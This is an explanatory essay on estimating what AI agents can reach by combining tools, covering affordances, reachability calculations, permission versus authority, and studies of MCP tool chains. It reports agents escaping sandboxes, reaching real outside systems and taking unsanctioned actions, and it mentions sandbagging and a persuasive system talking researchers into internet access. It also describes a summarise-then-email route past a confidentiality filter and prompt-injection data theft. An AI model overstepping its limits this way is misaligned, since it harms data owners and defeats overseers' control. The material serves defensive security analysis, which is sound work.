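# Measuring what an AI agent can do when its tools combine

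## Tools, affordances and three meanings of capability

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result until it finishes or gives up. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that read, compute or change something outside the model, such as a search engine, a command line or an email account. The people who set up an agent usually pick each tool for a particular purpose, but the agent can call the tools in any order and feed one tool's output into another. What it can do therefore depends on how the tools combine, which is much harder to survey than the list of tools. These combinations matter most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon.

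### One task and its tool calls

Suppose a small company sets up an agent to total its supplier invoices every month. The office manager gives it four tools. One lists the files in a shared folder, one runs commands on a machine that holds a copy of that folder, one opens web pages and one sends email. The manager then asks it to add up October's invoices in pounds and send the total to the accounts department.

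The model only takes in and produces text. The scaffold, the program around the model, runs the loop, passes on tool calls and manages memory. It gives the model the request and a description of each tool. When the model writes a call to the file tool, the scaffold recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result, the names of three PDF files, to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes a command that extracts the amounts from the files. One invoice is in euros, so the next call opens a web page with exchange rates. A fourth call converts the amount and adds up the total, and a fifth emails it. These calls form a tool chain, in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. For example, the sum can't be calculated without the exchange rate, and it has to be ready before the email is sent. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message or uses up its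 token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt.

The nominal grant is the set of tools, permissions and network access that the manager listed. The manager intended the command line for arithmetic and the browser for exchange rates. But an agent with both may also be able to download a program and run it, and an agent that can read files and send email can email the whole folder to a stranger. Neither possibility is on the list. A careful manager would run the commands inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and services an agent can reach. That might stop the downloaded program, but it wouldn't stop the email, which the agent sends with a different tool.

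Usage of these terms varies a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts tools as part of the scaffolding, and its example is an external calculator that improves a model's mathematics. Separating the two is useful because one scaffold can serve many tool sets. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets software offer tools to AI agents, makes it easy to swap one set for another.

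### Affordances and permissions

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for an opportunity that an environment offers to a particular creature. In an example from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a chair offers an adult a place to sit and a toddler something to climb. The philosopher Anthony Chemero later defined affordances as relations between an organism's abilities and features of its environment. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) expands this definition into a formal scheme of actors, objects and surroundings.

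In AI evaluation, the meaning of "affordance" has shifted towards the environment's side of that relation. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, define a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023). On this definition, a command line is an affordance even for a model too weak to write a working command. Besides tools, affordances include the people who read a system's output, since it can affect the world through them, and the number of users it reaches.

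*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use a capability through an affordance. For the invoice agent, the email account is an affordance, and a rule that it may write only to company addresses is a permission. A nominal grant normally mixes the two. It can also miss some affordances. If one of the PDFs contains the login for a supplier's website, the agent has that login whether or not anybody intended it to.

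### Absolute, contextual and reachable capability

Sharkey and colleagues treat a capability as a behaviour that a system could exhibit, and distinguish three sets of these behaviours. Absolute capabilities are what the system could do with any possible affordances, including ones it has no way of getting. Contextual capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has now. Reachable capabilities are what it could do with its current affordances plus all those it could eventually obtain.

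They illustrate the difference with addition. A model such as GPT-4, they suggest, may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, so six-digit addition lies outside its contextual capabilities. If the model can browse the web, however, it can find a calculator page and add the numbers there, so six-digit addition is within its reachable capabilities. The arithmetic is dated, but the example still matters for agents because a tool meant for reading web pages supplies a missing skill. The table includes this example and two more of theirs, and its last row extends the sum by one step.

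| Situation | Behaviour | Contextual? | Reachable? | Absolute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's files sit in cold storage and nobody has loaded them | Chatting | No | No | Yes |
| A model has no internet connection | Browsing the web | No | Only if it could obtain a connection | Yes |
| A model has a browser but is poor at arithmetic | Adding six-digit numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same model also has a calculator tool | Adding six-digit numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

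The sets nest, and a little notation (not theirs) makes it plain why. Write *B(A)* for everything a system could do with a set of affordances *A*. If *A₀* is what the system has now, its contextual capabilities are *B(A₀)*. Let *A\** be *A₀* together with whatever the system could obtain by using *A₀*, then whatever it could obtain by using that, and so on until nothing new turns up. Its reachable capabilities are *B(A\*)*. Its absolute capabilities are the union of *B(A)* over every conceivable *A*. Since *A₀* is part of *A\**, and *A\** is itself one of the conceivable sets,

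*B(A₀)* ⊆ *B(A\*)* ⊆ ⋃ *B(A)*.

Now give the system another tool. *A₀* grows, and *A\** grows with it or stays the same, so the contextual and reachable sets can only get larger. The absolute set does not move, because the union already ran over every conceivable collection of affordances, the new one included. (The argument assumes that an extra tool never removes an option. That holds for what a system *could* do, though a long tool list may well lead an agent to choose badly.)

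Training can do the opposite. A model learning from a fixed body of text can only output predictions for the current batch, so its contextual and reachable capabilities stay small, while its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal. A developer can therefore finish training with a system that has had no way to use many of its capabilities, and the first broad set of tools makes many of them usable at once. This is partly why Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to look at changes in affordances as well as at new models.

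Tools don't change an agent's absolute capability, but absolute capability strongly affects what an agent can reach with the tools it has, so two agents granted the same tools can differ enormously in their reachable capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can act only by talking to researchers through a terminal. Its contextual capabilities are slight. But if it is persuasive enough, it might talk the researchers into giving it internet access, and then its reachable capabilities include whatever it could do online.

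The definitions are imprecise in places. Read literally, "any affordances whatever" includes a machine that does the entire job when a key is pressed. Any model that can press a key would then be absolutely capable of nearly everything, so the term is useful only with some unstated limit on which affordances are realistic. The border between contextual and reachable capabilities is also unclear. One could argue that a model with an open browser already has every public web page, including calculators, so six-digit addition was within its contextual capabilities all along. This hardly matters for estimating danger, since the reachable set contains the behaviour on either reading.

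### Whose capability it is

A claim that an AI "can" do something must also specify whether it is about a model or a system. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the distinction with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. Sharkey and colleagues also use the system as their unit of analysis, and they include in it the standing instructions that precede a user's request and any database from which the model retrieves text. Under this definition, hacking software is an affordance, so adding it leaves absolute capability unchanged. But if somebody pastes the software's manual into the system's instructions, the manual becomes part of the system, and absolute capability rises if the model learns something new from it. Most tools come with at least a short manual, so granting a tool often both adds an affordance and raises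 absolute capability.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw the boundary much more tightly. They count only the core mathematical function as the model and treat everything else, including the scaffold, as background conditions of a test. They regard this choice as largely a convention, and suggest that it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed across all evaluations. They also allow that a sufficiently complex scaffold amounts to a new model. The choice can change the verdict on a capability. In one of their examples, a filter perfectly blocks every harmful answer of some kind. The system of model plus filter then lacks the ability to give such answers, but the model still has it in general and lacks it only in that deployment. Removing the filter restores the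 ability without further training.

Regulators have addressed the same question in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. The chapter applies to models, not systems, but its glossary treats one model with access to different tools as several versions of that model, and says developers should consider all the versions that together make up the risk. It also lists "capabilities to use tools" under capabilities and "access to tools" under affordances. The invoice agent needs both the capability to write commands and access to a machine that can run them.

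### Capability and propensity

Propensity is how likely a system is to do something it is able to do. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content, but users who found the right wording (a "jailbreak") got that content anyway. The model had the capability all along, and its refusals reflected a propensity. Similarly, the invoice agent is able to email the folder to a stranger, but how likely it is to do so is a separate question, and the answer might change if one of the PDFs contained a malicious sentence.

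Testers can establish a dangerous capability by finding a setting in which the system exhibits it. To establish a propensity, they need to know what the system does across a representative sample of settings, and the space of settings is vast. Sharkey and colleagues therefore expect capability tests to be easier. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, adds a third property, control, which is whether safety measures still work when the model actively tries to get round them.

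Capability and propensity are hard to separate in an actual test. A model that refuses a task scores zero, just like a model that cannot do it. A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability, possibly to avoid restrictions. To deal with refusals, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has an ability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds *when its output is best explained as an attempt*. Testers would discard the responses that were not attempts and score the rest. Harding and Sharadin concede that this becomes less reliable when few attempts remain, and deciding what counts as an attempt is hard if the model is underperforming on purpose.

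### What a test can show

A test shows what an agent does under one grant. The company might try its agent on twenty old sets of invoices, in a sandbox with saved copies of web pages instead of the live internet, and find that it gets all twenty totals right. This is good evidence about how well the agent totals invoices, but very little evidence about what it could do with a live browser and a working email account, and still less about what it could do with things it found by using them. People who worry about dangerous capabilities want to know the extent of *B(A\*)*, but they have only a few samples from *B(A₀)*, or from the smaller grant that seemed safe enough for a test. Grey and Segerie recommend varying affordances from minimal to maximal during testing, which helps by giving samples from several grants, though the testers still have to think of those grants.

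One good demonstration is enough to show that a system can do something, because the claim is only that it does so under *some* conditions. Failures are weaker evidence, because the claim that a system cannot do something covers *all* conditions, including every prompt, every scaffold and, if the claim concerns reachable capability, every affordance the system might obtain. No finite number of failed tests can rule out all of these. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can show that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities but cannot conclusively show that it is not.

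A model may fail a task for many reasons other than inability. Harding and Sharadin give the example of an expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes a mistake because the room is dark. A language model's scores can similarly shift with the wording of the prompt, the way the software splits text into pieces and the method of choosing each next word. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has published an account of an exercise in which governments tested agents together, which notes that small changes of method had made large differences in earlier rounds. Testers respond with elicitation, work to bring out a model's full performance through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. The elicitation gap is the remaining difference between the performance they measured and the performance better elicitation would have shown.

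A correct answer doesn't always show that a model has the ability being tested. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything will correctly add 23 and 34. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on that set would be poor evidence of causal reasoning. They suggest varying the question to check. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if "+" becomes "plus". Less evidence may be enough for harmful abilities, since a lucky success can still do harm. Harding and Sharadin note that a single situation in which the model does the harmful thing can be cause for concern.

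Tests can also overstate what an agent can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" that is mostly of this kind, in which systems do well on benchmarks and then disappoint in real work, where tasks are messier. A test can overstate an agent's usefulness and still understate its danger, because a benchmark score is an average over tidy tasks, while danger depends on the best the agent can manage, perhaps only once. Failed attempts are also some evidence that an agent lacks a capability, and fifty failures by a skilled team with good tools are much stronger evidence than one failure with a careless prompt.

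Sharkey and colleagues hoped that researchers might eventually get past the asymmetry by examining a model's internal structure. If they found that the model had no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it would be unable to explain how to make a biological weapon. Sharkey and colleagues judged the methods of 2023 inadequate for this. Even with perfect methods, the prediction would be most reliable for a model without tools. A model with a browser may be able to look up what it does not know, so a guarantee about the agent would also have to cover what its tools can reach.

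## Computing in advance what a set of tools can reach

The people setting up an agent can get a first estimate of what its tools can reach without running it. If they write down what each tool needs and what it produces, a short calculation gives every outcome that some sequence of calls could lead to. Computer security researchers have studied versions of this problem since the 1970s, when they wanted to know which users of a shared machine could end up with access to which files.

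### Needs and yields

Call anything that may hold in the agent's situation a fact. "The agent has a web connection" is a fact, and so is "the model has read the salary file". Each tool *t* has a set of facts that it needs, *N(t)*, and a set that it yields, *Y(t)*. The calculation starts from *R₀*, the facts that hold before the first call, and goes in rounds:

1. Find every tool whose needs are all among the current facts.
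2. Add everything that those tools yield.
3. Go back to step 1 with the larger set, and stop after a round that adds nothing new.

In symbols, each round computes

*Rₖ₊₁* = *Rₖ* ∪ ⋃ { *Y(t)* : *N(t)* ⊆ *Rₖ* },

and the set at which it stops, *R\**, contains everything the tools can reach. This is the same repeated step that leads from *A₀* to *A\** in the definition of reachable capability, carried out on a written list.

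The procedure always stops, because every round but the last adds at least one fact and the list of facts is finite. The order of the calls doesn't matter, because facts only accumulate and no call can block a later one. The procedure also doesn't have to check each chain of tools separately. With 22 tools, there are 175,560 ways to call four different ones in a row, but each round checks only 22 entries.

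In reality, facts don't always accumulate. An agent may delete a file or use up a one-time password, and some tools work only while something, such as a lock, is absent. An analyst can safely ignore these losses and conditions, because doing so may add outcomes to the answer but never removes any.

### Four permitted steps

Suppose an office assistant can read files, fetch web pages, summarise text and send email. This scenario adapts one from *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent writes a summary for managers from a salary spreadsheet and some published benchmarks. The company's one precaution is a mail tool that blocks any text copied straight from a file marked confidential. The assistant starts with access to a shared folder, a web connection and a mail account, but has no email addresses outside the company.

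| Tool | Needs | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| Read file | Folder access | Salary figures, marked confidential |
| Fetch page | Web connection | Pay benchmarks; an outside email address |
| Summarise | Salary figures; pay benchmarks | An unmarked summary that contains salary figures |
| Send email | Mail account; outside address; unmarked summary | Salary figures outside the company |

In the first round, the assistant can read the file and fetch the page, which adds the salary figures, the benchmarks and an address to the set. It can't send the summary yet because the summary doesn't exist until the second round adds it. In the third round, the mail tool has all its inputs, so the assistant can send the summary, which adds "salary figures outside the company" to the set. The fourth round adds nothing, so the procedure stops.

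The company permitted all four calls. Jiang and colleagues call this failure "permission laundering". An agent passes each tool's permission check, but the sequence as a whole has an effect that the policy forbids, because some step transformed the restricted data or mixed it with other data.

The same table can be used to test a remedy by deleting a tool's row and running the procedure again. For this to work, the table also needs rows for the model's own abilities, including the ability to produce any rewording of a text it has read. Without that row, deleting "Summarise" gives the wrong result that the salary figures stay inside the company, because the language model in any real agent can summarise a file without a tool. Deleting "Fetch page" looks more promising because the outside address then never appears, but another file in the folder might contain one, and the model may well remember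 a newspaper's public address from its training.

### What the answer bounds

If the list is complete, no sequence of calls can produce a fact that is missing from *R\**, but a fact's presence in *R\** means only that some sequence might produce it. The calculation assumes an agent that finds every route and carries out every step perfectly. It also treats a page that supplies the missing address one time in a thousand the same as a page that always does. For both reasons, *R\** overestimates what a particular agent will manage.

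Jiang and colleagues give some idea of the size of the gap between what a set of tools can reach and what a model does with them. They ran five models with real tools and no defence on tasks designed to cause forbidden data flows, and the attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. A reachability calculation on the same tools would give the same answer for all five. The models with lower rates aren't necessarily less skilled, since an attack also counts as failed when the model notices the trick and declines. The gap therefore depends partly on ability and partly on propensity.

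*R\** can also be too small, which is the more dangerous error. This happens when the calculation misses an effect that nobody listed. The table lists fetching a page as only bringing information in, but the site's owner can also see which page the agent requested. The same tool can therefore carry a little information out, and the calculation gives a false "no" if the list omits that effect. This is a practical worry because agents do find resources that nobody listed.

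An analyst can add a row for every effect that comes to mind and still have no way to tell whether the list is complete, so a longer list does not fix this. The analyst can, however, write the rows coarsely. "Can send some text to some outside party" covers many effects that a precise description would leave out, but it also produces more false alarms.

### Permission and authority

The table shows the difference between what an agent may do directly and what it can bring about. Security researchers were slow to separate the two. Early models tracked who could obtain the right to open a file. Bishop and Snyder (1979) pointed out in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* that a user might get the contents without ever obtaining that right. In their example, Baker and Charlie each have private files and share a mailbox. Baker has no right to read Charlie's files,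 but he asks Charlie to copy one into the mailbox, Charlie does, and Baker reads the copy. A third user, Abel, who is entitled to take over Baker's rights, can then read the copy too, though Charlie may think that only Baker will see it.

A copy is not quite as good as the original, because Charlie might leave something out and later changes to the file don't reach the mailbox. These limits do little to protect secrets, since even a partial or outdated copy can reveal them.

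Bishop and Snyder gave four rules for such indirect flows and a test for them whose running time grows linearly with the size of the system. Under their rules, two passive objects in a row, such as one file linked to another, block a flow because an active party has to move the information between them. An agent's tool set has hardly any such barriers, because the model sits between every pair of tools and can move anything it has read from one to the other.

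The computer scientist Mark Miller turned this into a general distinction, first in print with Jonathan Shapiro and then in his thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006). Permissions determine what a program may do to the things it can access directly. Authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through permitted dealings with other programs. Suppose Alice may write to the file that lists a computer's user accounts, and Bob may only talk to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has the authority to change the file without permission to do so. A nominal grant is mostly a list of permissions, but people worried about an agent's danger want to know its authority.

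Bob's current permissions are trivial to look up, but Miller calls it unsafe to judge by them, since they don't reveal indirect access. Bob's eventual authority, *EA*, is the right thing to ask about, and computing it exactly is intractable because it depends on what every program involved will do. That leaves upper bounds. One of them, *TA*, uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes that every program does its worst. Another, *BA*, also uses the known behaviour of some programs. They nest:

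*EA* ⊆ *BA* ⊆ *TA*.

Such bounds give what Miller calls "a reliable 'no' or 'maybe'". An outcome missing from either bound is also missing from *EA*, but one inside a bound may or may not happen.

*TA* is easy to compute, but an analyst who relies on it will reject many safe arrangements. In the office example, *TA* ignores the mail tool's filter, so it counts emailing the raw spreadsheet as something the assistant can do. The table accounts for the filter, so its answer is closer to *BA*. A tighter bound like this depends on the tools behaving as assumed, and if the filter has a hole, the table's "no" can't be trusted. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later gave formal definitions of these bounds for a small programming language.

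The distinction also complicates the standard advice to grant as little privilege as possible. Miller notes that it is unclear whether this means least permission or least authority, and that the two are very different. An agent with four tools has fewer permissions than an agent with those four and six more, but both have the same authority if the extra six only offer new ways to do what the four could already do together.

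### Why no algorithm covers every case

The office example was easy partly because the list of facts was fixed. Real agents create new things, such as files, accounts, programs and further agents, and each can have its own permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that once a system can keep creating things, there may be no general way to determine who can gain which right.

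The model is a table with a row for each subject, meaning a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file (subjects are objects too). Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A system has a fixed set of commands for changing the table. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a few basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give anybody the right to read it.

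The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that lacked it. If the question is taken literally, the answer is nearly always yes, because owners can give rights away. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the trusted subjects from the table first and then asking what the remaining subjects could do.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system, by showing that the commands can imitate a Turing machine. This is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. The imitation works as follows:

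- Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the subject for the next square.
- The symbol on a square becomes a right that its subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes a further right of this kind, which only the subject for the current square has.
- Each possible move becomes a command that checks for the old state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones. If the machine runs past the end of the tape used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

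The right that stands for the machine's final state then appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so no algorithm can decide safety for every system. Harrison and colleagues point out that one fixed set of commands can imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, so even an algorithm designed for that system alone can't decide safety in every case.

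If no command can create anything, the table has finitely many possible states, so an algorithm can in principle check them all. But the problem is still complete for polynomial space, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. Limits on memory and disk make real systems finite too, but Harrison and colleagues note that this doesn't make the question easy.

They did find one manageable case, in which every command performs a single basic operation. The shortest route to a leak then never enters the same right into the same cell twice, so its length can't be much more than the number of rights times the number of cells. Tripunitara and Li later found and fixed a mistake in a proof about how hard this case is. The proof had wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic. The case is too restricted to be of much use, because a single command can't even create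 a file and make its creator the owner, which takes two operations.

According to Miller, the 1976 theorem means that it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design rules for which the safety of a system is undecidable. People often take it to mean that nobody can ever establish whether a system is safe, which Miller calls a misunderstanding. Harrison and colleagues make the same point by comparing safety to ambiguity in grammars. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people still prove that the grammars of particular programming languages are not.

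For tool sets, the solution is to track kinds of things instead of individual things. The office table has one fact for "an unmarked summary that contains salary figures", however many summaries the assistant writes. Grouping summaries this way keeps the list of facts finite, so the procedure stops. It also makes the answer less precise, because all such summaries are treated alike even if the assistant can send only some of them.

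### A system where the question is easy

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed that fixing the rules can make the problem tractable even though users may create as many new things as they like. Their approach became known as the take-grant model. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets it out as a diagram of points joined by arrows, in which each arrow carries the rights that one point has over another. Subjects can change the diagram in just four ways:

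- **Take.** If *x* has the take right over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* has over something else.
- **Grant.** If *x* has the grant right over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has over something else.
- **Create.** A subject can make a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove.** A subject can give up rights that it has.

Even these rules combine in unexpected ways. Suppose that Ann has the grant right over Carl, and that Carl can read a report. The grant right only lets Ann pass rights to Carl, but she can still get his right to read the report, by a route that follows an example of Snyder's. She creates a folder over which she has both take and grant rights, and gives Carl the grant right over it. Carl uses that right to give the folder his right to read the report, and Ann then takes the read right from the folder.

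This is why the test for sharing ignores the direction of the arrows. In a diagram that contains only subjects, *p* can acquire a given right over *q* exactly when some subject already has that right and a path of take or grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects *p* with that subject. A computer can check this by tracing arrows from *p*, so the time grows in proportion to the number of points and arrows. Diagrams that also contain passive objects need extra conditions, but the test still takes linear time.

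The test for sharing assumes that everybody cooperates, but Carl might have refused. Snyder therefore also analyses theft, in which *p* gains a right without any original owner granting it, and works out the smallest number of subjects that must act before a right can move. Perfect cooperation is a pessimistic assumption about people, but it is close to the truth for an agent's tools, because an ordinary tool carries out any well-formed call that passes its checks. The test for sharing is therefore a better guide to tool sets than the test for theft.

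### Tools that run code

The table of needs and yields doesn't work for a tool that runs arbitrary code. Such a tool needs only a machine to run on, but its "yields" entry would have to include everything that any program could do on that machine, however narrowly the tool's purpose is described.

The analyst has to look at the host instead, meaning the machine and the account under which the code runs. The analyst lists the network addresses the host can contact, the files it can read or change, and the passwords and keys on it. The procedure then continues with these as the facts that the tool yields. A stored password may open a database that contains more passwords, so the later rounds can matter more than the first.

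On ordinary computers this set is large. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* explains why with the Unix command *cp*, which copies one file to another. The user gives *cp* two file names, and since these could name any files the user can open, *cp* runs with all of the user's authority over the file system. A different design would open the two files first and give *cp* access only to those. In another of the paper's examples, a solitaire game could read the user's email and sell the interesting parts without breaking any of the operating system's rules. A command line that an agent runs under a user's account also has all of that user's authority.

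Tools that aren't advertised as running code can have similar reach. An MCP server is a program that offers a group of tools to agents. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) point out that such a server runs with the privileges of its host process, which may include access to local files, secrets, the network and services that require a login. They scanned 222 open-source servers written in Python and found at least one recognised type of software weakness in 191 of them (86%). A match with a known type does not prove that the weakness can be exploited. But where a flaw lets a caller run code, the tool's row in the table should match the host's.

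A bound that comes from the host doesn't depend on the agent's ingenuity, so the analyst can check a short list of facts about one machine instead of considering every program the agent might write. If the machine has no network connection, no stored credentials and no files that matter, then no program can send data out from it, as long as the sandbox has no flaw.

### Tool chains in published software

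A person can write the table by hand for one office assistant, but doing so for the thousands of tools published for agents is impractical. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, automated this work with a program called SCAN-MCP. It reads a server's source code and uses a language model to work out what data each tool takes in and what it can affect. For every ordered pair of tools on the server, the model then judges whether the first could supply something the second uses or create a condition the second requires. Ordinary code searches the resulting network for chains of at most four tools that start from untrusted input and end in an operation that could do harm.

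For each candidate that survives the checks, the language model proposes a sequence of calls and a visible effect they should have. Zha and colleagues call this proposal a reported finding. It becomes a confirmed finding only when a human analyst makes the calls on an isolated machine and sees the effect. Across 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reported findings, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains and the rest involved single tools.

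One confirmed chain combined a tool that writes files with a tool that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones. The safety check examines only the wording of a command, not the contents of any file the command runs, so together the tools can do what the check was meant to prevent. Another chain used three browser tools to send a local file to an outside website. The project's maintainers first considered this outside the scope of their security policy, but about two weeks later they changed how the tool handled files.

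The analysts tested every report from a random sample of 100 servers. They confirmed 105 of 130 single-tool reports and 19 of 20 chain reports. As a control, they restored the same starting conditions for each of the 19 confirmed chains and called the last tool alone, trying valid, repeated and encoded inputs. The harmful effect appeared in none of the 19 cases, so a reviewer who tested each of those last tools separately, with inputs like these, would have missed all 19 problems.

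It is tempting to multiply 8,422 by 19/20 and announce about 8,000 real vulnerabilities. Zha and colleagues warn against treating reports as prevalence, and their own figures show why:

- Twenty reports is a small sample. An exact 95% interval for the share confirmed runs from about 75% to almost 100%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers.
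- The sample doesn't resemble the whole. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all the chain reports and none of the twenty in the sample.
- Several reports can describe the same flaw. Grouping similar reports reduces the 8,422 to 6,848, and nobody has established how many distinct defects lie behind those.
- SCAN-MCP misses some chains. With its filters switched off it produced many more false alarms, but the analysts also confirmed 27 chains on the same 100 servers instead of 19.

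Nine of the 100 sampled servers had at least one confirmed chain, which is the closest thing to a prevalence figure. This is a lower limit for the sample, and it covers only chains inside a single server.

An earlier census, *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers, collected between April and July 2025. The paper looked at one pattern of data theft, in which an agent reads outside text containing hidden instructions, collects private data with another tool and sends it away with a third. It identified 1,062 tools (8.7%) that could serve in such an attack, spread over 370 servers (27.2%). The census counts possible parts of a chain, whereas SCAN-MCP reports proposed chains, so the 27% of servers and the 31% of reports aren't comparable. The supply of tools has been growing, but the difference in size between the two collections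 doesn't measure that growth.

The earlier study does cover combinations across servers, which SCAN-MCP leaves out. A file reader from one publisher and a mail tool from another can together complete a route that neither server contains. Many people connect an agent to several servers at once, and for them the calculation should include everything the agent can call and the machine it runs on. Publishers can't do this calculation in advance, because they don't know what else a user will install.

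## How agents find resources nobody listed

Agents at work sometimes discover resources that a reachability calculation left out, so observing them can fill some of the gaps.

"Discovery" covers several abilities, and an agent may be good at one and poor at another. Suppose the company with the invoice agent has since connected it to a catalogue of several hundred tools. When an invoice arrives in Danish kroner, the agent searches the catalogue and finds a currency converter that nobody at the company knew was there. The agent may also notice something in its surroundings, such as a supplier's login in one of the PDFs. Finally, if an invoice is a scanned image, the agent can write a short program to extract the text, which gives it a tool that didn't exist before.

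### Finding a tool in a catalogue

An agent with four tools reads all four descriptions before it starts. Thousands of descriptions would take up too much of the model's context window, so the scaffold usually provides a search function instead. The agent can then fail by not finding the right tool, or by finding it and calling it incorrectly.

In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models separate scores for finding tools and for making valid calls to them. From 13 April to 13 May 2026, five models traded cryptocurrencies and American shares at live prices with pretend money. Every four hours, each model gathered information and decided whether to trade. In one version, the models had to search a large and varied collection of tools for what they needed. Qwen3-Max scored 0.736 out of 1 for finding tools, the lowest of the four models with tool scores, but 0.978 for making valid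 calls. Grok-4.20 was better at finding tools (0.805) but much worse at calling them (0.666). Only GPT-5.4 did well at both, with 0.920 and 0.998.

Better catalogue search would help Qwen3-Max, while Grok-4.20 would gain more from a scaffold that corrects faulty calls. Either change could help the agent achieve more, even if the model and the resources it is formally granted stay the same.

Trading profits would not have shown any of this. Grok-4.20 made the highest return in this version of the test despite having the lowest overall tool score. Over the month, pairs of models swapped places 21 times in the ranking by profit and never in the ranking by tool score. But the overall tool score depends partly on the judgement of another language model, which is from the same Qwen family as one of the models tested. The scores for finding and calling tools come from the logs.

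### Noticing what the environment contains

An experiment in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, by Britain's AISI, shows how much an agent can learn from inside a sandbox. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI initially blocked all outside network access, leaving only an internal connection to language models, and asked the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why it had been deployed.

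The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the full name of the AISI employee operating the agent. It identified the cloud provider and the hardware, and worked out how its requests reached the language models. It reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. Nobody had listed any of this as something the agent could learn. Most of it came from names and identifiers in computer settings.

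AISI could check these findings because they concerned its own staff, systems and research, and it describes the timeline as accurate. After each round of prompting, AISI tightened the sandbox and let the agent try again. The agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways, which one lucky guess could not explain. It concluded that it was inside an evaluation by combining what it saw with what it already knew about AISI's work from training. A model that had never read about AISI might have concluded less from the same clues.

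AISI had told OpenClaw to explore, so the experiment shows what an agent can find, not how often agents go looking without being told to. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) measured this in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes with something useful outside, and recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

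Agents have also gone beyond what their operators intended in ordinary tests and everyday work. Four cases came to light between July and October 2026:

- OpenAI ran several models in an isolated test environment, and they reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts.
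- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had a simulated network to attack, and instructions saying it had no internet access, but reached the real systems of three organisations.
- AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July test in which agents with open internet access took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.
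- During evaluations and internal use, Claude had a tool for fetching web pages and reached restricted data, a server and sensitive forms on real websites, with minimal impact according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

These cases show two kinds of mistake. In the first two, a calculation based on the written grant would have wrongly put outside organisations beyond the agent's reach. In the AISI test, the agents had access to the open internet, so the same calculation would have left open whether they could reach outside organisations. The surprise in that test was mainly about propensity, meaning what the agents tended to do.

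### Writing a new tool

An agent that can run code can make tools for itself. When AISI examined how nine models attempted a set of hacking exercises, it found that three built up Python programs step by step, writing their reasoning into the programs as comments. The models had been given a command line and a way to run Python, but a list of the supplied tools would not have included the programs they wrote.

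A program the agent writes cannot exceed the host machine's limits, but it can let the agent do much more within them. A task that would take five hundred calls may need only one if the agent writes a loop. If the scaffold keeps files between tasks, the agent can also reuse the program later, so a list of tools made on the first day is soon out of date.

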